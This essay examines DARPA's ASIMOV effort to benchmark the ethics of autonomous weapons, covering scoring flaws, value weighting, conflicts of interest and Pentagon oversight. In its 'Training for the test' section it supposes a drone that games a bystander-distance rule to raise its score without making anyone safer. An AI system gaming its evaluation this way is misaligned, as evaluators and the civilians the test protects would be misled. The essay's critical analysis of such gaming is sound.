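Practice in making moral decisions can harm the person who gets it. Moral injury is lasting distress over what one did or failed to do, and a medic who left a man to die may suffer from it for years. *A Taste of Armageddon* (Cappuccio, Galliott and Alnajjar, 2022) considers whether autonomous weapons could reduce moral injury by relieving soldiers of killing, and treats moral injury as a deterioration of character. If that is right, making terrible choices can damage the capacity that Vallor wants practice to build.

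The protection would probably be weaker in triage, because an autonomous weapon can take a soldier's place, while a medic using triage software still works among the casualties. She might feel less guilty because she didn't choose, or more guilty because she followed a ranking she doubted. No known measurements from triage show which is more common.

Letting software rank casualties could spare a medic a distressing choice, but it would also remove some of the learning. When a medic is troubled by a decision she made, she may think back over it and work out what she missed and what she would do next time. She has less reason to do this when the software decided. Learning requires reflection and correction, not years of distress, so an army could try to keep the reflection and correction. A few days later, a senior medic could ask her how she would have ranked the casualties and discuss her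 reasons. This would be weaker practice than deciding under pressure, but it could still teach her something.

Vallor proposes a compromise in which the military automates decisions only where human judgment is consistently and gravely inadequate, and preserves plenty of opportunities for people to decide elsewhere. In triage, that might mean using software only when no medic can reach the casualties.

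### A study of medics

An experiment could test these claims by randomly assigning medics to four groups for a year. Three groups would work through the same ten simulated cases each month and spend equal time discussing them with a senior medic.

| Group | What the medics do |
|---|---|
| Unaided practice | Decide every case themselves |
| Delegation | Accept or reject the software's ranking |
| Practice with software | Decide first, then compare their choice with several profiles |
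| No exercises | Carry on with normal duties |

All four groups would take the same kind of test, without software, at the start, after twelve months and three months after that. Some test cases would list patients for treatment in an unlawful order, and researchers would record how often medics noticed. They would also count the morally important facts each medic mentioned without prompting. In cases without a right answer, experienced medics who didn't know which group each medic was in would rate the medic's reasons and ignore which patient the medic chose to treat first. A questionnaire would measure distress.

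Researchers would need about 85 medics in each of two groups to have a 90% chance of detecting a 10-point difference in average scores for noticing unlawful rankings. This assumes that the scores have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points and that no one drops out.

If the delegation group did worse than the unaided group, that would directly support Vallor's argument. If it also did worse than the group with no exercises, delegating would seem to weaken judgment, not merely fail to build it. Giving a random half of the delegation group one unaided refresher session before the last test would help distinguish lost skill from lost attention, because medics who recovered after one session had probably just stopped paying attention.

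The distress results would be less informative, because a simulated death troubles people less than a real one. To learn whether delegation prevents moral injury, researchers would have to follow medics after real mass-casualty events, which might take many years because such events are rare.

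## Whether ethical performance can be scored

Researchers can assess how well a medic reasons about a moral choice by asking experienced medics to rate her reasons. ASIMOV is meant to rate autonomous weapons automatically, across many simulated scenarios. Suppose an army is choosing between two companies' drones for guarding checkpoints, one labeled "Responsible ARL5" and the other "Responsible ARL7". The labels give the army a reason to buy the higher-rated drone only if the gap between them reflects a difference in how the drones treat people.

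### How DARPA judges a benchmark

A benchmark in this program is a whole test, including the scenarios, the observations to record and the rules for turning those observations into levels. DARPA's 2024 call for proposals judges its quality by three measures:

- **Coverage** is the share of scenarios that the benchmark can measure. If it can measure 800 out of 1,000, coverage is 80%. The target is 80% in the first phase and 95% in the second.
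- **Repeatability** is the share of nearly identical scenarios that receive the same levels. If 30 out of 50 do, repeatability is 60%. The targets are 68% and 95%.
- **Compactness** is the number of inputs in the full benchmark divided by the number in a reduced version that works almost as well. Cutting 100 inputs to 40 gives 100/40 = 2.5. DARPA left the target open.

The repeatability target is hard to meet because each result contains a level for each of the Pentagon's five AI principles. If the levels vary independently and each repeats 95% of the time, all five will repeat together only 77% of the time (0.95⁵). For all five to repeat together 95% of the time, each would have to repeat about 99% of the time.

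DARPA's examples of minor variations are a missing piece of data from the weapon's software and a switch from one kind of sensor to another. A level that changed for such reasons would be of little use. But if the gunman at the checkpoint drops his rifle and raises his hands, a drone that fires should get a much worse result, even though the scene looks almost the same. Deciding which variations are minor is therefore an ethical judgment.

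### Consistent scores that measure nothing

A benchmark that gave every weapon level 5 on every principle could still do very well on DARPA's measures. In testing terms, it would be reliable but not valid, like a bathroom scale that always shows 70 kg, which is perfectly consistent but useless because it doesn't measure weight.

| Measure | Result for the useless benchmark | Second-phase target |
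|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 100%, if any result without an error message counts | 95% |
| Repeatability | 100%, if getting the same levels is enough | 95% |
| Compactness | 100, if one input replaces 100 | Not set |

This benchmark would give the same level to a drone that shoots surrendering soldiers and a drone that spares them.

DARPA's wording partly excludes such a result. At one point the call defines repeatability as the share of trials in which the benchmark returns the "correct level", so the useless benchmark would fail wherever the correct level isn't 5. But DARPA's worked example counts only how many scenarios got the same scores (30 of 50), not whether those scores were correct. The definition of coverage is similarly loose, since it includes scenarios measured "correctly, or without outputting an error".

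Shrinking the benchmark could also make it less valid. The reduced version has to keep only 90% of the coverage from the first phase, so a contractor can drop inputs that seldom matter. If a white flag appears in one scenario out of 200, ignoring it would lower coverage by at most half a percentage point, but the benchmark would no longer test whether a weapon avoids attacking people who surrender. The "impact factor" that DARPA wants contractors to calculate for each input would prevent this only if it reflected how serious a mistake is as well as how often it occurs.

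### Where the correct level comes from

Under DARPA's call, each contractor proposes its own ground truth, meaning the correct answers. A contractor could decide that a drone deserves Responsible ARL5 if it holds fire whenever a bystander is within 50 metres, and then show that its benchmark returns ARL5 for every such drone. This would show that the benchmark applies the contractor's definition correctly, but not that the definition is good.

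A government team evaluates the benchmarks and can supply its own scenarios, and the program's ethics advisers review how the tested algorithms behave "from a human vantage point". These outside reviewers could reject a bad definition, but none of the three measures records how often they agree with the benchmark.

To test the benchmark's validity directly, military lawyers, officers and humanitarian workers could watch 100 simulated engagements and rate the weapon's conduct without seeing its benchmark scores. If the experts largely agreed with one another and with the benchmark, that would be good evidence for it. If they agreed with one another but not with the benchmark, it would need correcting. If they disagreed among themselves, there would be no agreed rating to compare it with, and a single score would not show their disagreement.

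### Whose values count

LaCroix and Luccioni argue in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* (2025) that an ethics benchmark is impossible. Any benchmark compares answers with a ground truth, so one for ethics assumes that moral facts exist and that researchers know them. Philosophers disagree about whether such facts exist. If they do not, a benchmark can measure only how closely a system matches the views of some group.

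LaCroix and Luccioni's main example is the Moral Machine, an online survey in which people choose whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. The survey measures what people say they want on average, but it doesn't follow that a car ought to act that way. LaCroix and Luccioni add that moral dilemmas make poor test questions because philosophers use them to expose conflicts between theories and intuitions, and they have no right answer by design.

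LaCroix and Luccioni would prefer researchers to talk about values, because researchers would then have to state which values they mean and whose they are. DARPA's call partly does this by limiting the benchmark to military doctrine, the law of war, rules of engagement and ethical standards "that can be enumerated". Kitware (2024) described its $3.9 million ASIMOV contract as measuring how well systems align with US military operational values. A test could show such alignment without settling whether moral facts exist. But people living under a drone's flight path may not share those values, and the label "Responsible ARL7" does not indicate whose values it reflects.

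LaCroix and Luccioni also argue that, even if ethics had a ground truth, no benchmark could cover all the rare but dangerous situations a system might meet. This is a good reason to distrust a high score, but a low score is still useful. Crash tests cannot reproduce every accident, yet a car that fails a test is probably less safe than one that passes. Similarly, an army has reason to worry about a weapon that does badly in simple simulations.

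### Inside a published score

In a drone test published in May 2026, Diller and colleagues rate the ethical difficulty of each observable, such as recognizing a vehicle, from 0 to 100. In their example, the difficulty of recognizing vehicles depends on the time of day, rain, fog and the drone's altitude.

These conditions make it harder for a drone to see without making the ethical decision harder. Perception still matters, since a drone can't spare a bystander it can't see. But a better camera could raise a drone's level without improving its judgment, and under DARPA's call the program should measure how weapons reason about ethical situations, not how well they detect objects. Diller and colleagues' main experiment came closer to that aim by varying concealment and the density and proximity of civilians. Their simulator can also give a drone perfect information about nearby objects, which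 would let testers distinguish errors of judgment from errors of perception.

An observable's difficulty is the lowest rating among its conditions. A flight at noon in the thickest fog gets a difficulty of 10, because noon rates 10 even though the fog rates 100. This rule makes high levels harder to earn, but an "easy" scenario can still be hard in one respect. Some of the drone's failures near bystanders in easy scenarios may have happened in scenarios of this kind.

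The treatment of failure is a bigger problem. In Diller and colleagues' worked example, three observables have difficulties of 30, 80 and 50, and the score is the lowest difficulty among those the system passes. A separate confidence figure is the share of observables it passes. Suppose the observable rated 30 is whether a drone holds fire near bystanders, and two drones differ only in whether they do so.

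| | Score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that always holds fire near bystanders | 30 | 100% |
| Drone that never does | 50 | 67% |

The more dangerous drone gets the higher score because its failure drops out of the calculation. Diller and colleagues chose this method to track successes and failures separately, and they discovered their drone's weakness from the confidence figures. But a label such as "Responsible ARL5" shows only the level, not the confidence. Confidence alone could mislead too, because in the example it counts all failures equally. If 100 observables counted towards a level, a drone that failed only the one about bystanders would have a confidence of 99%. Developers could prevent both problems by capping the level of any weapon that endangers protected people.

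Some of the principles are also difficult to test with a simulated drone. DARPA's examples of what contractors might measure include whether developers took deliberate steps to minimize bias and used methods that others can audit. An inspector would have to check this by examining the developers' work. Diller and colleagues acknowledge that a simulation can't measure the reliability of a physical kill switch, which affects whether people can govern a weapon.

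Even so, their experiment is evidence that a benchmark can reveal an ethically important fault. A test of mission success alone would have missed the drone's failure near bystanders. A useful next step would be to add a rule against marking targets near civilians and see whether the results improve, as they should if the benchmark is valid. Diller and colleagues tested only one system and plan to test others. They call their scores repeatable but do not report coverage or repeatability as DARPA defines them.

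Google DeepMind has a separate robot-safety benchmark, also called ASIMOV. *ARC* (2026) summarizes its results, which are unrelated to DARPA's program.

### Trading one value for another

Anyone who combines several values into one benchmark score has to decide how much weight to give each. In *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025) propose ways to calculate these weights automatically, but they assume that each value can already be measured. They work at the University of New South Wales, which holds an ASIMOV contract, and acknowledge Pentagon funding without naming the program.

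In an invented example, testers compare two kinds of scenario in which an army might use an autonomous weapon. Scenario 1 scores 15 for force protection (keeping one's own troops safe) and 4 for proportionality, while Scenario 2 scores 8 and 10. The testers consider using the weapon preferable in the scenario with the higher weighted total.

| Basis for the weights | Force protection | Proportionality | Scenario 1 total | Scenario 2 total |
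|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the simulated results | 0.54 | 0.46 | 9.94 | 8.92 |
| Distance from an expert's expectations | 0.07 | 0.93 | 4.77 | 9.86 |
| Difference in information between attributes | 0.50 | 0.50 | 9.5 | 9.0 |

The ranking reverses when the weight on force protection falls below about 46%. Equal weights favour Scenario 1, for example, but reducing the weight on force protection to 45% would favour Scenario 2.

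None of these methods derives the weights from moral importance. Akay and colleagues write that if casualties are high in every scenario, "casualties contribute less to the decision and should be given less weight". That is reasonable when choosing between options that would kill the same number of people, but not when deciding whether any of them is acceptable. In the method that uses an expert's expectations, proportionality gets 93% of the weight because the simulation's results for it were further from the expert's estimates, not because the expert thought it mattered more.

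The entropy method also seems to do the opposite of what Akay and colleagues intend. They want a value to count for less if its results vary by similar amounts across the options, but entropy is highest when the amounts are equal. Force protection, whose variation is split 74% to 26%, therefore gets more weight than proportionality, whose variation is split 20% to 80%.

Akay and colleagues reply in advance that a commander will have approved the measurement scales, so the scores already reflect her priorities. They also conclude that their results show the importance of human judgment. But in any weighted sum, enough safety for one's own troops can make up for poor proportionality. The law of war doesn't allow this, because an attack that would cause excessive civilian harm is unlawful however many soldiers it protects. A benchmark could instead require a minimum proportionality score before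 any other factor counts.

### Scoring obedience

DARPA includes the commander's intent among the observables a benchmark might use, and calls adherence to it a key part of ASIMOV. Adherence is worth measuring because a weapon that doesn't follow its commander's intent is dangerous, and because armies depend on obedience to lawful orders.

But obeying an order can also be wrong. Suppose the commander wants the gunman dead, but he surrenders before the drone fires. A drone that shoots him fulfils the commander's intent and commits a war crime. If the benchmark gives credit for obedience, that credit could partly offset the crime in the drone's score. The alignment score from In the Moment similarly rewards matching bad preferences. Testers could check for this problem by using pairs of scenarios that differ only in whether the order is lawful. Obedience should raise the score when the order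 is lawful and sharply lower it when the order is unlawful.

### Training for the test

Once a score affects which weapons an army buys, developers have a reason to improve the score by any means available. If a benchmark penalizes firing with a bystander within 50 metres, a drone could learn to wait until the bystander is 51 metres away, which would improve its score but make the bystander hardly any safer.

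Saab, which leads an ASIMOV team with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, says its method of gradually making scenarios harder also "helps autonomous systems learn operationally efficient and ethically aligned actions". Training on difficult scenarios may well make weapons better, but if developers later test a weapon on the same scenarios, a high score may show only that it has learned them.

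Generating new scenarios for every test would keep a weapon from learning the test scenarios in advance, though it could still learn the patterns of the software that generates them. A government team could also keep some scenarios secret. That secrecy would conflict with DARPA's plan to release its tools publicly, which would let outsiders find errors in them. DARPA could publish the scoring rules and many examples while withholding the scenarios for the final test.

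### Character and conduct

Peter Asaro, a philosopher and the vice chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, objects to the program on more basic grounds. He told The New Republic that ethics "isn't quantitative" and that people develop moral character over a lifetime, by sometimes making bad decisions and learning from them. In his view, ethics isn't learned the way a computer can learn a task, by practising it billions of times.

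This objection is strong against calling a weapon ethical but weaker against measuring what a weapon does. A driving test can show that someone stops at red lights without showing whether she is considerate. Character matters most in situations nobody thought to test, where a good soldier may notice something no rule mentions. Software can learn from mistakes in a simulator, but only from what its designers count as mistakes, whereas a person can come to see that the standard she learned was wrong.

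### What a score could still offer

Compliance with the law is easier to check than ethical conduct in general. A simulator can record whether a drone struck a building on a no-strike list or entered a forbidden zone, and checking either requires no theory of ethics. An applicant for ASIMOV funding told The New Republic that, in theory, an AI could follow the law of armed conflict far more strictly than people do.

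Proportionality is harder to check because it requires comparing expected civilian harm with military advantage, and the law gives no formula for doing so. Akay and colleagues acknowledge that both are difficult to quantify. A benchmark should therefore report the no-strike result separately from any proportionality score, so that readers can distinguish facts about the drone's behaviour from judgments by the benchmark's designers.

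Another possible benefit is a shared vocabulary. Crootof (2024), in *Front- and Back-End Accountability for Military AI*, argues that technologists, policymakers and critics of autonomous weapons often talk past each other. A common understanding of "Traceable Readiness Level 5", she writes, would help engineers design safer systems, allies make their weapons work together, and regulators write detailed rules. Crootof, a law professor, was DARPA's first visiting scholar on ethical, legal and societal implications, but wrote in a personal capacity.

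The benefit depends on fixed definitions. Diller and colleagues let users adjust the tables that determine difficulty, which helps them fit the test to a mission, but two countries could then both report level 5 and mean different things. DARPA planned to select from the contractors' work to produce a common benchmark, but it stated in its call that the program is not trying to create a formal standard.

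More specific claims about individual weapons systems would be useful even without a common scale. Deane-Peter Baker, who leads the University of New South Wales project, told ASU News that international discussion has stayed general and his team wants to evaluate the "specific ethical readiness" of particular systems. A diplomat can do more with evidence that a particular drone marks targets beside civilians than with a general claim that autonomous weapons are dangerous.

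Defenders can also present ASIMOV as a test of whether ethics can be measured at all. Klausutis, the program manager, said at the outset that it might be impossible, and Crootof told The New Republic that it would be useful to show more definitively whether a computer can capture ethics. This is a good reason to do the research, but only if some result would count as evidence that ethics can't be measured. A contractor could meet every target for coverage and repeatability with a benchmark that measures the wrong thing. Low agreement with independent experts would be more informative, provided DARPA published it. DARPA expected in its call that contractors would need permission before publishing results, but said in December 2024 that the work would be public.

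### Questions in place of a score

Commanders could use a list of questions instead. *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021), a study by the research organization CNA, lists 565 questions about the risks of autonomous systems, sorted into 13 groups. The questions come from hundreds of documents by supporters and opponents of autonomy in weapons. They cover matters that a simulated flight can miss, such as whether a human is legally accountable at all times, whether the mission needs autonomy, and whether the mission could last so long that the original risk assessment no longer holds.

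A list of questions has no weights, so a good answer about troop safety can't offset a bad one about civilians. But answering 565 questions at one minute each would take more than nine hours, so a commander would need a much shorter list for most missions. A hurried officer can also tick boxes without knowing the answers.

Stumborg and colleagues want the Pentagon to turn the questions into requirements that it can write into contracts and test. Benchmarks could supply some of the answers. Suppose a commander asks whether a drone can operate safely near civilians, and testers tell her that it marked targets beside bystanders in 22 of 40 simulated flights. She can combine this with what she knows about the area and decide not to use the drone in a crowded town. She could not learn from a label of "Responsible ARL5" how the drone behaves near civilians.

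Scores can also be useful in training. West Point, the US Army's academy, describes software that lets cadets practise using autonomous weapons in tactical games. For each course of action, a statistical model produces a confidence score for whether the action complies with the law, and identifies the features of the situation that most affect the score. The training modules use those features for coaching. A flawed score does less immediate harm here than in a decision to field a weapon, because cadets and instructors can question it before anyone's life depends on it.

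## The charge of ethics-washing

Critics who accuse programs like ASIMOV of ethics-washing object that labels such as "Responsible ARL7" give weapons legitimacy without constraining them. A drone with that label sounds safer than one without it, even to people who know nothing about the test behind it.

### Three accusations under one name

The term "ethics-washing" is modeled on "greenwashing", and its early targets were technology companies. *Ethics as an escape from regulation* (Wagner, 2018) objects to companies that offer ethics in place of legal rules. *Ethics washing is when ethics is a substitute for regulation* (DataEthics.eu) quotes one of Wagner's examples. A member of Google DeepMind's ethics team repeatedly told a 2018 conference how ethically the company was acting. She blamed the British government for a scandal in which the health data of 1.6 million people had changed hands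 without a legal basis.

Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, agrees that people use the word "ethics" to support deregulation and self-regulation. But she warns against rejecting ethics itself just because some companies use it for show. Harcourt (2026), in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, adds that criticism of AI can hide people's own responsibility for the values AI embodies. For example, a critic can show that "Responsible ARL7" means little without asking who wanted a drone that picks targets quickly, or who voted to pay for it.

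The charge against a military program can mean any of these:

- **Insincerity:** the people in charge don't care whether weapons behave ethically and only want to look as if they do.
- **Powerlessness:** they may care, but nobody who finds a problem can make anyone fix it.
- **Eased acceptance:** the program makes officials and the public readier to accept autonomous weapons, whatever anyone intends.

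Suppose ASIMOV's testers discover that a drone often marks targets beside bystanders. The answers to five questions would help to show which accusations are fair:

- **Independence:** do the people who designed the test profit if the drone passes?
- **Power:** can an ethics adviser stop the work or insist on a change?
- **Publication:** can she tell the public what the testers found?
- **Design:** does anyone correct the drone?
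- **Purchase and use:** does the army refuse to buy or field it until someone does?

A conflict of interest is a reason to suspect insincerity but doesn't prove it. The other four questions mostly concern power. None of them measures acceptance, which depends on how officials and the public react to the program.

### Weapons makers among the contractors

The weapons makers Lockheed Martin, RTX and Saab all won ASIMOV contracts. A philosopher on a rejected team told The New Republic that the result was "kind of an Onion headline", referring to the satirical newspaper. DARPA was paying Raytheon, now part of RTX, to work out the ethics of weapons that Raytheon would make. The philosopher had competed for the same money, but that does not remove Raytheon's conflict of interest.

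The payments themselves are probably too small to matter much to such large companies. DARPA allotted $5 million to the program for 2024 and $22 million for 2025. If seven contractors split the $27 million equally, each would get about $3.9 million.

A weapons maker can gain from shaping the tests used to evaluate its weapons. Suppose a company's drone detects objects well at night but often fails to recognize surrender. Its engineers could propose a benchmark with 40 measurements of night vision and one of how well the drone recognizes surrender. They might do so in good faith, since people tend to measure what they already know how to measure.

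DARPA's rules limit a contractor's ability to favour its own products. In the first phase, contractors must test their benchmarks on existing algorithms that are open to inspection, so a company can't give a high score to its own secret product. In the second phase, they may supply their own algorithms, but government evaluators must be able to see enough of the workings to verify the results. The rules are less useful against an interest that all the companies share, because every weapons maker gains from a benchmark that weapons can pass. The evaluators come from DARPA, the armed services and other parts of the government, which buys the weapons.

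There is also a good reason to involve manufacturers. The benchmarks require information from inside a weapon's software, such as the steps that led to a decision to fire, and DARPA expects that future weapons may need built-in "test ports" to provide it. Companies that helped design the test may be more willing to include the ports.

Peter Asaro, the philosopher who doubts that ethics is quantitative, was less troubled by the awards. When The New Republic asked whether he worried that contractors might set the ethical terms for their own weapons, he replied, "I mean, they do anyway." If he is right, the conflict of interest existed before ASIMOV. The program could even expose some of the companies' choices, as long as outsiders can read the benchmarks.

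Defenders can also point to the universities. The University of New South Wales leads one of the seven projects, and ASU News lists specialists in law, psychology, biology and computing on its joint team with Arizona State University. These researchers don't sell drones, so they would lose nothing directly if a weapon failed.

University researchers can still depend on the people who fund them. Parviainen's *Big Tech's Capitalization of AI Ethics* describes a "virtue economy" in which technology companies act as buyers and university ethics labs as suppliers. A team hoping for another DARPA contract could face similar pressure, since it would have little reason to conclude that nobody can score ethics. There is no evidence that this has influenced the Australian and American team, but university awards show only that the team doesn't depend on weapons sales, and it could still depend on the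 Pentagon.

### What the ethics advisers can do

DARPA planned a separate group, led by an outside contractor, to advise on ethical, legal and societal implications (ELSI). Its members review how the tested algorithms behave, comment on the test scenarios, and advise the contractors on breaking military values down into components.

In its call for proposals, DARPA promised to "review" the advisory group's input. It did not promise to follow the advice, and the call did not mention any right for the group to veto a benchmark, stop a test or publish a dissent. DARPA planned to engage the advisers outside that call, so their own contract could give them further powers.

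The call does give the ELSI group a say in one decision, how to define compactness, the measure of how far a benchmark can shrink. DARPA wanted to agree on the definition with the group and military operators. This could be useful because the advisers could reject a definition that let contractors drop rare but grave events such as a surrender. But it gives the group much less influence than a say in whether anyone should use the benchmark.

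Program managers hold most of the power at DARPA. Crootof writes that they choose the problems, set the measures of success, select the contractors, and decide which designs advance. Advisers can help managers foresee misuse. Crootof thinks this advice might even end a program, but the adviser would first have to persuade the manager.

An advisory role has some advantages. A manager may show early plans to an adviser who can't block them, and plans are easiest to change at that stage. If advisers had a veto, DARPA might choose more compliant ones or consult them later. Giving advisers a right to publish instead would avoid some of these problems. If DARPA rejected advice about surrendering soldiers, for example, the group could publish the advice alongside DARPA's reasons, leaving out anything secret.

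Although DARPA made mixed statements about publishing results, its call required contractors to share interim versions of their benchmarks with a panel of outside technical experts at least twice a year. Diller and colleagues' open account of their drone's failures is also encouraging. But allowing contractors to publish results doesn't allow ethics advisers to publish their objections. US law generally requires formal federal advisory committees to hold open meetings and keep public records, but DARPA stated that it did not intend to request such a committee for ASIMOV under the call.

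### Advice that changed a design

The best evidence that DARPA's ethics advisers can influence a system comes from an earlier program, Urban Reconnaissance through Supervised Autonomy (URSA). An ELSI working group met regularly with the program and, as Crootof tells it, recommended making the system more transparent and easier to explain, and its interface more intuitive and less likely to bias the operator. The engineers welcomed much of this advice as good engineering and changed the design. The changes gave operators more information and options, which reduced the risk of certain accidents and helped the system reflect what the operator wanted.

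These are real changes, and a less biasing interface could reduce automation bias, but the evidence is thin. Crootof was working with DARPA when she described the changes, and she gives no measurements of how much they helped.

URSA also shows ethics advice having influence only where it also served engineering goals. A clearer screen helps the operator as well as the civilian. Crootof's account doesn't show what would happen in a harder case, such as advice to delay a drone by a year because it can't recognize surrender, even though the engineers consider it ready.

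### Responsible AI at the Pentagon since 2025

The Defense Department mostly determines whether anyone acts on a bad ASIMOV score. It has not rescinded its five AI principles or the six tenets in its 2021 memo. But Alissa Czyz, who directed a recent review of the tenets for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), told NPR that the memo is not a department instruction, according to KJZZ. Officials on four of the ten projects reviewed said their projects' requirements did not align with the tenets.

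The Responsible AI Division, which promotes the principles, is understaffed. It had filled only three of its ten authorized posts by February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). By April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were still incomplete. A working council that lets different parts of the department share solutions stopped meeting in late 2024, before the current administration took office, and did not meet again until August 2025.

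In 2025, the department moved the division's parent office under its research and engineering arm. MeriTalk's *DoD Moves CDAO Under Research, Engineering Arm* quotes an official who called the result "a powerful innovation engine" and promised no additional layers of review. The parent office had also lost many senior leaders and technical staff since the start of the administration. Its officials told the GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during the restructuring.

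In a speech at SpaceX in January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". According to the U.S. Department of War's official account, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he announced a team with authority to waive requirements not set by statute, and described barriers in testing and evaluation as "operational risks". He also ordered monthly reports on how fast AI projects reach deployment, and called these measures "the new benchmarks" for programs across the department.

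Hegseth has also changed what "responsible AI" means. According to Lawfare, a core part of his definition is "objectively truthful AI capabilities employed securely". A drone that resisted hackers and correctly identified a gunman as surrendering would meet that part of the definition even if it then shot him. MS NOW's *Hegseth shrugs at Grok scandals, partners with Musk’s generative AI model* reports that he also promised AI that would not be "equitable". He probably meant this politically, since he ruled out "woke" AI too, whereas the department's principle concerns unintended bias. But "equitable" is one of the five qualities that ASIMOV's contractors are trying to score.

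The GAO recommended that the department deal with the staff shortage and give the council a formal charter. The department agreed but had done neither by October 22, 2026. That was only eight days after the report came out, so the delay means little yet. The earlier vacancies matter more, because the department had authorized all ten posts in 2023.

### Whether any purchase depends on an ethics score

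No known Pentagon purchase depends on an ethics score, partly because the research is unfinished. DARPA left creating a formal standard to future programs, and nobody could fairly reject a drone for lacking a score that the Pentagon hasn't defined.

Congress has shown how a standard could become binding. According to Lawfare, the latest defence act orders the department to develop security standards for AI and makes them a requirement in relevant contracts. No comparable law exists for ASIMOV's readiness levels. Hegseth's team could presumably waive a minimum level set only by department policy, but it could not waive one set by statute.

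Congress may pass such laws, though they may not include an ethics score. The 2026 act provides for a team to assess AI models, according to *Five AI policy wins in the NDAA*, in which the advocacy group ARI describes measures it supported. A Senate committee has since approved draft rules on military AI and autonomous weapons, but the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* says it is uncertain whether Congress will pass them.

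Monocle's *Balancing ethics and efficiency* reports that the Pentagon designated the AI company Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" in March 2026, after its chief executive refused to relax limits that prevent fully autonomous lethal uses of its models. The decision gives other suppliers a commercial reason to avoid setting such limits, though officials could argue that an elected government, rather than a private company, should decide how the military fights.

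Spending on autonomous weapons is also growing far faster than the means of judging them. The Pentagon asked for $55 billion for its autonomous warfare group in fiscal 2027, up from $225 million a year earlier, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. ASIMOV's planned $27 million over two years is about one dollar for every 2,000 in that request. A small budget can still pay for a good test, but the test is only useful if somebody has to act on the result.

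The evidence therefore best supports the accusation of powerlessness. Advisers can improve a design when engineers agree with them, as they did in URSA. But nobody has shown that an ethics adviser or an ethics score can stop the Pentagon from buying or fielding a weapon.

### The case for sincerity

The evidence of insincerity is much weaker. According to DARPA, ASIMOV's manager, T. J. Klausutis, called the program "wildly aspirational" and told the public that it might not meet all its goals. Someone who only wanted to make weapons look ethical would have little reason to say publicly that the test might not work. Crootof also writes that before she arrived to advise anyone, a program manager had already planned research on how an undersea propulsion system's magnetic fields might affect the environment.

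The admission that the ASIMOV program may fail is good evidence of honesty, but it doesn't limit the Pentagon. DARPA's call doesn't require anyone to delay a weapon, even if ASIMOV's contractors conclude that nobody can measure ethical performance.

Hegseth's speech makes it harder to accuse the department's leaders of ethics-washing, which involves a claim to virtue, because the secretary openly puts speed ahead of alignment. His critics can object to the policy itself without proving that he is hiding it.

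Defenders also argue that without programs like ASIMOV, engineers would build the same weapons with no ethics review. This is overstated, because Directive 3000.09 already requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons. But those reviews don't require a detailed measure of how a drone behaves as civilians come closer, which Diller and colleagues' tests produced. An extra source of such findings is worth having, even if nobody is obliged to act on them.

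The argument fails if the new tools replace older protections. The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War* cites reporting that the Pentagon cut its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence from 40 staff to nine in early 2025. A defence official claimed that Palantir's Maven targeting software offers a "better layer of protection" for civilians. Maven isn't part of ASIMOV, but an official could likewise use a high readiness score to justify doing without the people who investigate civilian deaths.

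### Acceptance as a stated aim

The Pentagon is open about wanting ethics work to make AI easier to adopt. In its 2022 plan for responsible AI, the U.S. Department of Defense stated that the plan "helps to eliminate uncertainty and hesitancy" and lets the department move faster. DARPA argued in its ASIMOV call that technical standards often come before wider use, as with Bluetooth and mobile phones, and concluded that standards for autonomy would be critical to "wider acceptance of autonomy" in military and civilian life.

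The contractor CoVar (2026) connects ASIMOV's tools to the same goal. Its ASIMOV software, GEARS, lets users build scenarios and examine the conflicts in a dilemma. CoVar is now bringing GEARS to a follow-on DARPA project that, like In the Moment, studies how to match AI to a decision-maker's attributes. Its chief technology officer says the barriers to using AI in critical systems come from a lack of human trust, and CoVar expects its work to lead to "more rapid adoption".

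Even the GAO defends responsible AI partly as a way to speed adoption. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports that the watchdog linked the staff shortage to the Pentagon's wider AI ambitions for this reason. This argument may be the most likely to persuade the current leadership, but it is risky because it offers no reason to keep a practice that slows adoption.

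Wider acceptance is a problem when it grows faster than safety does, but it isn't always bad. DARPA compares its readiness levels to the US electrical code, which sets rules for safe wiring. People are right to accept electricity in their homes more readily when electricians follow such a code, because the wiring is safer.

In a hypothetical case, an army flies 1,000 drone missions a year, and 2% of them, or 20, wrongly harm a civilian. A benchmark helps engineers halve the rate to 1%. Commanders, reassured by the scores, then triple the number of missions to 3,000. The number that wrongly harm a civilian rises to 30, even though each mission is safer and everyone involved was sincere.

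The result changes if the extra 2,000 missions replace attacks that the army would have made anyway with less accurate weapons. If 3% of those attacks had gone wrong, they would have caused 60 cases. The total then falls from 80 to 30, so wider acceptance spares 50 people.

There is good evidence that DARPA intends ASIMOV to ease acceptance, but no published figures show which of these outcomes is closer to what it would bring about, so that effect is unproven. Researchers could begin by giving officers the same description of a drone with a good ethics score, a poor score or no score. If officers were more willing to field the drone with a poor score than the one with no score, the mere existence of an ethics test would be reassuring them, even when the result should have discouraged them.
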